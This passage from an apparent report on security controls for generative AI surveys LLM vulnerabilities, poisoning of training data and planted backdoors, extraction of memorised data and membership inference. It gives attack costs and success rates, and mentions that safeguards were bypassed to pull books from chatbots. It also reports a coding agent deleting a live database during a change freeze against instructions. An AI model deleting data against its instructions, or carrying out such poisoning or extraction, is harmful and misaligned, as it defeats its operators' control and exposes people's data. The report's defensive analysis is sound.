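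Of the 2,888 vulnerabilities reviewed, 2,772 were judged to have nothing to do with language models. Another 75 were in language-model software, but an attacker could exploit them without the model's help, for example by making a chat program write a file where it shouldn't. Only 41 required the model to exploit, 1.4% of the total and about a third of the 116 connected with language models. In one of the 41, an attacker could get an AI agent to write a malicious expression that the surrounding program then ran as code.

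Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of those 41 flaws were rated critical, a larger share than in any of the groups they compared. The flaws were also harder to repair. When the researchers had automated coding agents try to fix them, using models such as GPT-5.2-Codex, the success rate was on average 10.8% lower than for conventional flaws. On average, 72.3% of the agents' patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. These repairs were to the code around a model, so even that code is not always simple to fix.

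The 1.4% probably understates the problem, because public databases list flaws in specific versions of software. A jailbreak of a hosted model, or a badly designed prompt inside one firm, rarely fits that format.

Whether the flaws seem new also depends on how they are classified. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 security advisories published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. Classified by coding error, the flaws were all of known types, mostly injection and the unsafe loading of untrusted data. The researchers then labelled 100 of the advisories by how the AI system was exposed. They assigned 44% to the supply chain, 20% to excessive agency (giving a model more power than it should have) and 18% to prompt injection, with some advisories in several groups. Both classifications can be correct for the same flaw.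 For example, a program that runs whatever code a model writes contains a familiar bug that an attacker can now exploit through the model.

The new routes rank much higher in expert opinion than in the databases. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a ranking of risks by about 29 practitioners with 6,639 public records, 6,297 of them from vulnerability databases. The practitioners put prompt injection first, but in the records it came around twelfth, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth. Lambros and Wilson, who lead the OWASP list, suggest that defences stop many attacks before they become public incidents. The format of the databases may explain as much of the gap.

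All of these are mainly counts of flaws, and a flaw may never hurt anyone. Evidence on actual incidents is thinner. An early collection, *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), had only 32 cases and traced many of them to neglect of ordinary good practice in security and privacy. The largest recent collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), has 487 public records on AI agents from 2022 to September 2026. It doesn't report how many involved a conventional vulnerability, but it does separate attacks from failures that had no attacker. The table covers the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action.

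| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against reading such figures as failure rates, since they reflect what people chose to publish. Even so, 34 of the 81 harmful cases had no attacker. The NIST taxonomy covers only attacks, so it omits these failures, and most of the thirteen risks in the webinar also involve an attacker.

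In one of the registry's cases, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a change freeze and after repeated instructions not to change anything. Scanning the agent's code would not have revealed this behaviour, and no patch could guarantee that it won't recur. Applying AC-6, the least-privilege control, would have prevented the loss by denying the agent's account permission to delete the database.

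## Poisoned training data

Nobody can find a backdoor just by reading a model's weights, so developers have good reason to catch poisoned data before training, when a person or filter can still examine the text or images. This is hard because much of the data comes from people the developers don't know.

### How poison gets in

Publishers often distribute large image datasets as lists of web addresses and captions, because the pictures take up too much space or are under copyright. Each user of a list downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. By then some domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose which pictures later users download from it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) calculates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a popular list. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled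 between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. At the time, the researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset of this size.

Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia makes its downloadable copies on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time a false edit to be live when a copy is made. The edit then stays in that copy even after editors correct the page.

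Many other sites let anyone post a comment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead they took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, swapped the existing comments for their own and ran the pages through an openly published data pipeline. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the pipeline's filters. Together these give the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

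0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

That is small, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the same pipeline's training set. Advertisements didn't work for an attacker, because the text that crawlers save doesn't include their content.

Fine-tuning sets are smaller and usually private. But in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that developers often get them from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They also cite experiments that planted backdoors through the human ratings used to train the model that scores answers. An operator that retrains its chatbot on users' thumbs-up clicks therefore gives every user some influence over the weights.

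### What training does with it

Training shifts a model's weights towards fitting its examples, including any that are poisoned. The effect of the poisoned examples depends on how they relate to the rest of the data.

Corrupted text with no particular pattern makes a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of language models, one clean and one poisoned, and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Its relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share of the data, ε:

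Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective depends smoothly on ε, the exponent *a* should generally be 2. A filter that removed 99% of the bad text would then leave one ten-thousandth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. In a simplified model that they solve exactly, *a* falls below 1 when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. At *a* = 0.5, the same filter would leave a tenth of the damage. In both cases, the damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, so an attacker has to supply more poison as the dataset grows.

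Poisoned data that repeats one claim produces a targeted error. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, those rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models kept proportionally less of the bias than smaller ones.

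Poisoned data creates a backdoor when it pairs a trigger with a behaviour. Clean examples rarely or never contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model has learned about it. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences the next token. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a trigger in the prompt draws the model's attention almost regardless of the surrounding words, and the likely outputs narrow to the attacker's choice. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined a harmless backdoor that switched models from English to French or German. The internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so a defender who finds where a model detects a trigger may still not know what to remove.

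Backdoors can harm confidentiality as well as integrity. Vassilev and colleagues also list them under privacy, presumably because a triggered model with access to confidential files could disclose the files.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that an attacker can poison a model with a roughly constant number of documents, regardless of how much training data there is. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%.

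Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured this as a rise in perplexity per token and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

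The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

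Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor. Anthropic says the finding concerns "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the finding doesn't show 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data.

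### A fixed count against a fixed percentage

The poisoned documents in the study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares the two assumptions. Its last column extrapolates to a training set much larger than any in the study.

| | 600M model | 13B model | Hypothetical larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion | 10 trillion |
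| Documents needed at 0.1% of tokens | 7,100 | 155,000 | 6 million |
| Documents needed at a fixed count | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Fixed count as a share of tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | 0.000004% |

A poisoning attack requires a fixed number of malicious documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, so a large model's size doesn't protect it. A bigger training set makes the attack easier because it draws on more places where an attacker can plant a document.

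If a filter removes a fraction *r* of bad documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 250/(1 − *r*). For a filter that removes 99%, that is 25,000 under the fixed count, however large the dataset becomes. With the same filter, the attacker would need about 15 million for the 13B model and 600 million for the hypothetical set under the percentage rule.

The filter still helps. If the attacker plants only 250 documents, two or three remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the study. The difficulty of planting 25,000 depends on how the attacker gets them into the training data. At Graf and colleagues' success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Another filter that removed 99% of them would raise that to 19 million pages.

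The 99% figure is the weak point because developers can measure it only on poison they know about. One attacker's documents also tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or hardly any. Graf and colleagues also had a model rewrite the training text, which removed crude poison such as gibberish but preserved the meaning of about two-thirds of the false claims.

Filters also discard good data. If the 13B model's training set consisted of 1,000-token documents, a filter that wrongly rejected 1% of them would discard 2.6 million good documents to catch 250 poisoned ones. A developer with data to spare might accept that loss, but nobody could read through all the rejected documents to find out whether an attack had taken place.

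### Later training and larger models

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive later training on clean data. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then used only clean data to turn the resulting models into agents. The backdoor, meant to make an agent run an attacker's command, was more effective in larger models. When the trigger was something that occurs in ordinary text, the success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. These rates count a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so a single attempt would succeed less often. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%.

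They also tried the rare string with just 2,500 poisoned documents, and the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents in the earlier study. The figure of 250 therefore seems specific to a simple behaviour in a model that has had no further training, and an overlay shouldn't use it as a general safety threshold.

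The largest models in this group of studies come from Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned backdoors into roughly 800 models for *ToxScreen*, a benchmark for detection methods. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data, usually 10%. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor at each model size.

| Behaviour after the trigger | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
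|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labels harmful messages safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Adopts a negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Disparages a named person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

The results show no steady trend with model size, although the models come from four different families, which could hide one. At 70 billion parameters, two of the four attacks worked almost every time and one hardly worked at all.

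### Image generators

The best-known poisoning experiments on image generators were meant to protect artists. *Nightshade* (2023) demonstrated attacks on single prompts, after which a model might draw the wrong thing for one word but everything else normally. A generator learns what a castle looks like mainly from pictures captioned "castle", so poisoned images compete with those pictures rather than with the whole dataset. The researchers hoped such tools would push AI developers to license artists' work instead of scraping it.

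*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a trained detector that flagged 93.8% of images altered with Nightshade and 50% of those altered with Glaze, a related tool that disguises an artist's style. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-to-image models can defeat image protection schemes. These findings help developers somewhat in cleaning a dataset, at the expense of artists who rely on such protection, but an attacker can still use a method that no detector has been trained on.

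Checking prompts for triggers at run time is less promising. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tried several scanners on models that handle text and images as one sequence of tokens. A gibberish detector caught 70% of prompts whose trigger used look-alike characters, but only 4% to 6% of those whose trigger was an inserted word. The other scanners caught almost nothing.

### What each control catches

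NIST lists SR-4, SI-7, SI-10(5) and CM-3 as candidates for its predictive AI overlay but has not yet written any AI-specific text for them. Each would block only some of the routes into training data.

When an attack comes to light, the provenance record that SR-4 requires shows what else the same source supplied and which models were trained on its data. But the record is too coarse to show, for example, that a stranger wrote the comment at the bottom of a respected newspaper's page. Graf and colleagues suggest processing comments separately from articles, giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. For ratings and contractors' examples, an overlay could require a record of each contributor and a cap on how much each can contribute. If the fixed-count result holds, the cap should be a number of examples, because a percentage would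 allow more poisoned examples as the dataset grew.

SI-7 (integrity checks) covers the expired domains. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. If the publisher of an image list includes a hash for every picture, users can discard pictures that someone has swapped. Carlini and colleagues recommended this to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted it. The check also rejects pictures that a website has only resized or recompressed. More seriously, a matching hash proves only that the file is unchanged, so a poisoned example that was in the dataset when the publisher computed the hashes will pass.

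SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. An investment firm that fine-tunes a model on letters its own staff wrote can easily apply it and shut out the public. If the firm adds letters from clients, outsiders can contribute again. A developer who needs a large part of the web can't be so selective, and even a trusted source such as Wikipedia accepts edits from strangers. For that case, Carlini and colleagues propose copying pages in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones. Requiring approved formats does little to prevent poisoning, because poisoned text can be ordinary prose.

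CM-3 (change control) requires someone to review and approve changes. NIST's sample entry for the related control CM-2 counts data and pipeline configurations as part of a system's approved configuration, so adding a dataset or loosening a filter would need approval. This catches an insider who slips in examples unannounced, and it gives the firm an earlier version to retrain from. It misses poison that was already in a dataset when the reviewer approved it, unless the reviewer reads some of the data. For a small set, that works surprisingly well. If 250 of 10,000 letters are poisoned, a random sample of 100 includes at least one about 92% of the time:

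1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

Continuously retraining on user feedback undermines CM-3 because there is never a finished dataset to approve. An overlay could require operators to collect feedback in batches and review each batch before training, though the reviewer would still have to recognise poisoned data.

The remaining safeguard is testing for backdoors, which fits under SA-11 (developer testing) or CA-8 (penetration testing). Ordinary quality tests are a poor substitute. In *ToxScreen*, poisoned models' average scores on general tests stayed within about 2.5% of a clean model's, although scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by up to 10%.

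Specialised scanners do better when the trigger is a fixed phrase. Microsoft's scanner exploits the tendency of backdoored models to reproduce fragments of their poisoned training data, including the trigger. It also relies on part of a trigger often being enough to set off the behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms, but it needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 candidate tokens on each model, and the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. They had included the trigger among the candidates, which a real defender couldn't count on doing. Methods that searched for a trigger by optimising the prompt never found it.

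Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 samples from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, and only one was related to it. Some poisoning has no trigger. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a trigger scanner flagged none of 18 models poisoned this way, although the text it drew from each one contained fragments of the biased content. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes the same objection to searching for triggers in models that write code. An overlay entry on backdoor testing should therefore have operators look for both triggers and the behaviour they fear, such as unsafe code or praise for one company.

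Since no one can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider controls outside the model more practical, such as limiting an agent's permissions or having a person confirm risky commands. These controls wouldn't help with a chatbot poisoned to favour one company's shares, because it only answers questions.

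## Private data that a trained model can give back

Training data can leak even when nobody has tampered with it. If the investment firm's chatbot has memorised part of a client letter from its fine-tuning data, a user who types the first half of a sentence from that letter may get the second half back, including any phone number in it.

### Why some records stick

Each training example changes the model's weights slightly, making the model more likely to reproduce that example. Usually the changes from similar examples combine, and the model learns a pattern, such as how letters about pensions begin. A phone number follows no pattern, so the model can predict its digits only by memorising them, and a single example rarely changes the weights enough for that. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences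 in their training data.

A fine-tuned model is more likely to give back private data that was repeated in its training set. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set, each between one and fifty times. They then prompted the fine-tuned models with the text that had come before each value. The models almost never returned values planted once. Gemma-2-2B, a model of about 2 billion parameters, returned 88.1% of the values planted ten times, and LLaMA-3.2-1B returned 64.4%. Gemma-3-1B returned hardly any of the values planted ten times, but 61.7% of those planted fifty times.

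Each group contained different values, so some groups might have been easier to memorise. To check, the researchers repeated the same 50 values more often in Gemma-2-2B's training data. The share that the model reproduced rose from zero at one repetition to 36% at five and 90% at ten. Repetition clearly matters, but an overlay can't specify a count that is safe for every model.

A larger model can also memorise more, since it has room for details that a smaller one would lose. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which memorisation rose consistently with both model size and repetition.

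Fine-tuning on a small private dataset repeats records even if each one is unique, because developers often train on the set several times. The private records also come last, with little further training to make the model forget them.

### Extraction

An extraction attack gets a model to reproduce a training record. Extraction is hard to prove because a good model can also guess common phrases or copy text from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how a model performs on training text and on similar text it has never seen. In the paper's Wikipedia test, a 32-billion-parameter model completed unseen ten-token passages about a quarter as often as it completed passages from its training data. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A correct phone number is much shorter but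 is still good evidence, because its digits are so hard to predict.

In 2023, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* showed that image generators such as Stable Diffusion could reproduce near-copies of training images, including photographs of real people. An operator that fine-tunes an image generator on customers' or employees' photographs should expect the same risk.

The largest extractions from commercial chatbots involve books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four systems in August and September 2025, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

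| System | Share of the book recovered | Did they have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The Gemini run cost about $2.44 and the Claude run about $120. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, and attempts on a novel published after the models' training recovered nothing. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, and famous novels exist in many copies online. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a model would reproduce a letter that appeared once in its training data. They do show that a system can have safeguards against copying and still contain the text.

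Fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three commercial-scale models on some authors' books and tested them on others. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, considers that measurement invalid because it counts matches of only five words and the prompts were detailed summaries that could give away the wording.

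Cooper seems to be right about the headline figure. In the tests across authors, 76.6% of the words Liu and colleagues counted were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. But some long matches are hard to dismiss, and Cooper accepts them as genuine. For the novel *Coraline*, runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of the book. Both sides agree that fine-tuning can make a model output text it memorised in earlier training. A firm could therefore fine-tune a downloaded model on harmless data and find that it reveals private text from a dataset the firm has never seen.

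### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer used it in training. If a firm had fine-tuned a model only on letters to clients under investigation for fraud, confirming that one client's letter was in the training data would reveal that client's investigation. Vassilev and colleagues list membership inference and training data attacks separately under privacy compromises, as NISTAML.033 and NISTAML.037, and an overlay should also treat them separately because the defences differ.

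In a strong attack, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and learns how each kind responds to it. The attacker then checks which kind the target model resembles. Researchers usually score such attacks by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

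Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test how well membership inference works on pretraining data (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). With 128 reference models per attack and one pass through a dataset of the usual size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Extra passes helped the attacker, raising one model's AUC from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Few real attackers could train this many models, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to the everyday risk, at least for models of this size.

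The same experiment shows that identifying a training record can be much easier than extracting it. Of the 1,000 records that the membership attack rated most likely to be in the training set, 713 were. Yet Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of them in practice. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Small fine-tuning sets are much more exposed. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned without privacy protection on several datasets. The strongest attack reached an average AUC of 0.98 to 1.00. It used a second model, trained the same way on other records from the same source. An insider could probably build such a model, but an outsider with only chat access would struggle to.

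A firm can't rely on membership scores to find out which records will leak. Noor and colleagues tried three such scores on their planted values, and the best predicted which ones the model would return with an AUC of only 0.691. A firm that wants to know whether its model gives back phone numbers has to try to extract some.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set of outcomes S:

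Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Pr means probability. M has to involve chance, so that the same data can lead to different models. S could be all the finished models that complete "Ms Ortega's number is" correctly. Under the inequality, the probability of getting such a model when training with Ms Ortega's letter is at most e^ε times the probability when training without it, plus a small allowance δ. The number e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection because it requires the two probabilities to be closer together.

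If ε = 2 and we ignore δ, then e² is about 7.39. An attacker who thinks it equally likely that the firm did or didn't use the letter starts at odds of 1 to 1. Anything the attacker observes about the model is at most 7.39 times as likely if the letter was in the data as if it wasn't, so the odds can rise to at most 7.39 to 1. That is a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 88%.

| ε | e^ε | Highest probability from even odds |
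|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

By this measure, ε = 8 guarantees almost no protection, but real attacks perform well below the ceiling. Marek and colleagues found that fine-tuning at ε = 8 cut the average AUC of the same attack to between 0.73 and 0.78. At ε = 0.1 it was 0.61 to 0.64, although the ceiling in the table also applies to AUC and should have kept it to about 0.525. Some of the apparent success may be noise, or the attack may have detected another difference between the two groups of records.

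In the usual method of training with differential privacy, the program works out how each record would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, a step known as clipping. It then adds up the changes from a large batch of records, adds random noise to hide what any single record contributed, and uses the result to update the weights.

Noor and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning, clipping alone, and clipping with noise at ε = 5. The table shows how many repetitions it took before each model reproduced at least half the planted values. It also gives each model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, where guessing would score about 33%.

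| Model | Ordinary | Clipping only | Clipping and noise | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Not by 50 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Not by 50 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Not by 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | Not by 50 | Not by 50 | Not by 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

With noise, none of 9,600 attempts recovered a value. This result is stronger than the mathematical guarantee, which covers only one record. If a value appears in fifty records, ε is multiplied by fifty, so a guarantee of ε = 5 becomes ε = 250, which is worthless. The result is good evidence about these attacks on small models, but not proof about other attacks or models. Accuracy fell sharply, and VaultGemma did no better than guessing.

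### VaultGemma and its cost

VaultGemma is a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google released in September 2025. Google trained it with differential privacy from the start instead of adding protection during fine-tuning. In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every earlier Gemma model they compared.

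The 88% ceiling applies to one sequence, not to one person or document. A long document fills several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. In the blog post *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences. They recommend protecting each user's data as a unit when a developer can tell which data belongs to which user. The investment firm knows which client each letter belongs to, so it should treat all of one client's letters as a single record.

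VaultGemma's privacy protection set its performance back by about five years. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, while the comparable Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8% and GPT-2, released in 2019, scored 6.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, it scored 39.1%, below both Gemma 3 (61.0%) and GPT-2 (47.9%).

It also protects only its original training data. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma in the ordinary way, it returned 45.8% of the values they had planted fifty times.

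Nobody seems to have openly released a larger model pretrained with differential privacy since then. Sinha and McKenna found that such training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual, which helps explain why. But *JAX-Privacy* (2026) mentions that Google has internally fine-tuned larger models, with multiple billions of parameters, using differential privacy. Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page lists work from October 2026 on provably private learning from federated data, which stays with many separate holders.

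Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) still chose VaultGemma as their privately pretrained model in September 2026. Their paper, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, reports another drawback of differential privacy. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For AI topics that were new to the model, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, without fine-tuning, scored 32.9%. The private models made up facts in place of those they had failed to learn. In these tests, perplexity, the usual measure of quality in this field, didn't reveal the problem. An operator that adopts differential privacy for confidentiality may therefore lose some integrity, and should test factual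 accuracy separately.

### Controls before and after training

NIST lists several relevant controls as candidates for its predictive AI overlay but has not yet written any text for them. The simplest is SI-12(2), which requires organisations to minimise personal information in testing, training and research. This helps because a model can't memorise a phone number that isn't in its training data. A few hundred letters with invented clients may work as well as ten thousand real ones for a chatbot that only has to learn the firm's tone. Another candidate, PT-3(1), covers data tagging, which would help the training program identify which records to leave out.

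Removing duplicates from the training data lowers the risk that a model will reproduce what remains, but most tools compare documents or long passages. If a client's phone number appears in fifty different letters, there are no duplicate letters to remove, and the model still trains on the number fifty times. An overlay should have operators count how often each identifying value appears, as well as each document.

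Under SI-19 (de-identification), operators remove those values from the dataset. Software can replace each phone number with a placeholder, and this helps even if it misses some. If it catches 98% of mentions, about one of the fifty survives, and values that appeared once almost never came back in the fine-tuning tests. This assumes that the misses are random. A tool that doesn't recognise Portuguese phone numbers will miss all fifty mentions of one. SI-19(7), which calls for validated algorithms and software, could require operators to measure the misses on a sample of their own data. Descriptions are harder to remove, since a phrase like "the founder of the town's only brewery" identifies someone without a name.

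Differential privacy has its own enhancement, SI-19(6), under which organisations add noise to results before reporting them. That wording suits published statistics, so an overlay for generative AI would have to explain that the noise goes into training. It should also set or request values for ε, δ and the unit of protection. A supplier who says only that a model is "differentially private" could mean that it protects one sequence at ε = 2 or one sentence at ε = 50.

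Once a model is trained, output filtering (SI-15) can compare its answers with a list of clients' phone numbers and block any match. It will miss a number that the model spells out in words, and it offers no protection once somebody has a copy of the weights. It also doesn't stop membership inference, which depends on the probability the model assigns to a text. Withholding token probabilities from users makes that attack much harder, and few chatbot users would notice the change.

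A firm can test whether a model gives back private data under SA-11 by planting invented phone numbers in the training data, repeating some more often than others, and then trying to extract them. It should keep a second set of invented numbers out of training for comparison. If the model reproduces the planted numbers, it will probably reproduce real ones too.

Unlearning a record after training is the least dependable of these options. It can fail by teaching the model not to output text that it still stores. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary safety training had this effect on Llama-3.1-405B. The original model readily reproduced books, the assistant version almost never did, and fine-tuning on one novelist's work brought most of the text back. A refusal therefore doesn't prove deletion, and a test for deletion should include some further fine-tuning.

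Retraining without the record is the reliable alternative, and it needn't take much computation. Many firms fine-tune with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. In the models that Marek and colleagues studied, this meant training about 1 million weights instead of 1 billion. If a client asks for deletion, the firm can discard the additional weights and train new ones on the remaining letters, provided it kept the original model and a list of the letters it used.

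### Retrieval instead of training

Keeping restricted records out of training and retrieving them on request preserves access rights and avoids most of these difficulties. The firm can correct or delete a letter in one place, and the next answer will reflect the change. It also doesn't have to choose an ε or accept lower quality from noise. Retrieval should be the default for facts about particular clients, and an overlay could require a written reason for training on such records.

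Retrieval supplies facts but is a poor way to teach a skill, such as drafting letters in the firm's style, so the firm may still need a small de-identified training set. Retrieval also has no effect on anything the model memorised before the firm obtained the model. The retrieved letters can leak from the context or the logs.

The search itself may reveal something about the stored documents, and protecting it can make answers less accurate. *ScoreShield* (2026) tested differential privacy on the similarity scores that a search program uses to rank documents. In one configuration, answers were 55.5% accurate without protection and 39.4% accurate with protection at ε = 1. The baseline, presumably the same model without retrieved documents, scored about 46%, so at that setting the firm would get more accurate answers with retrieval switched off.

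The separation also fails if the operator later trains on its own logs. The logs contain the retrieved letters and the answers based on them, often repeated many times for the clients who ask most. SI-12(2) should therefore cover conversation logs as well as the datasets a firm considers training data.

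## Tampered and stolen model files

An operator that runs its own model usually starts by downloading one from a public hub. The largest hub, Hugging Face, has more than 3 million public model repositories (folders of files), and anyone can upload one. If the investment firm downloads a model there for its analysts, opening the file could run malware on the firm's server. The file could also be a stranger's altered copy of a well-known model, or it could be exactly what a reputable developer released and still contain a backdoor. A digital signature exposes the altered copy but doesn't detect malware or a backdoor. Fine-tuning the model on the firm's own letters also makes the file worth stealing.

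### Files that run code when opened

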